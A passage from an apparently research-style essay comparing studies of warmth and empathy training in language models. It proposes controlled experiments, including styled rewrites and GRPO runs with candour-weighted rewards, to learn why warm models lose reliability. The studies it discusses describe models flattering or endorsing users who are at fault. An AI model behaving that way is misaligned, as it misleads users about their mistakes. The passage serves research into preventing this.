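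The GLM-5 team also treats forgetting as a normal hazard of training in stages. To recover lost skills, they use a final stage to train the model to match its own earlier versions on the tasks those versions had learned. A developer who adds warmth late in training could do the same to deal with the kind of damage Shi and colleagues found, but it would not help if the reward favours flattery.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

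Together, the two papers support a narrower claim than either makes alone, which is that training a model to be warm in every reply, without rewarding accuracy, often makes it less reliable. Some of that loss comes from the choice of training data, at least in small models, and neither paper shows that the rest is unavoidable. The study of hidden user goals also suggests that the source of the reward matters. When no simulated user wanted validation, empathy training barely changed how often the model endorsed users who were at fault.

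To separate the effect of warmth from its confounds, one team would need to run both controls on the same models, small and large. The team would have a single language model rewrite the same conversations in neutral, warm and cold styles, and would keep the original replies as a fourth version. Comparing the original replies with the neutral rewrites would show the effect of rewriting, and comparing the neutral rewrites with the warm ones would isolate warmth. If Shi and colleagues are right, the neutral and warm models should get worse by about the same amount. If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, the warm models should do clearly worse than the neutral ones, especially in free-text answers to users who are sad and mistaken.

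The team should also check whether the warm rewrites give the same assessments as the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve the content and compared a sample of 50 messages. If warm rewriting often turned "that is wrong" into "that's an interesting way to see it", the models learned from less candid examples, and better examples might solve the problem. A fifth version could test this by using warm replies that people had checked for a complete and plain assessment.

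The corresponding test for aggregation is to train with GRPO on three rewards: the PERM reward alone, the PERM reward with a candour score inside the harmonic mean, and the PERM reward with candour as a condition. Each version needs several runs, and the tests should include cases where the user was at fault as well as factual questions. If a candour score prevents the loss of honesty without reducing empathy much, the conflict comes mainly from what developers choose to reward. If empathy stops improving as soon as candour affects the reward, the conflict is real for that model, and the aggregation rule will determine which attribute is reduced.
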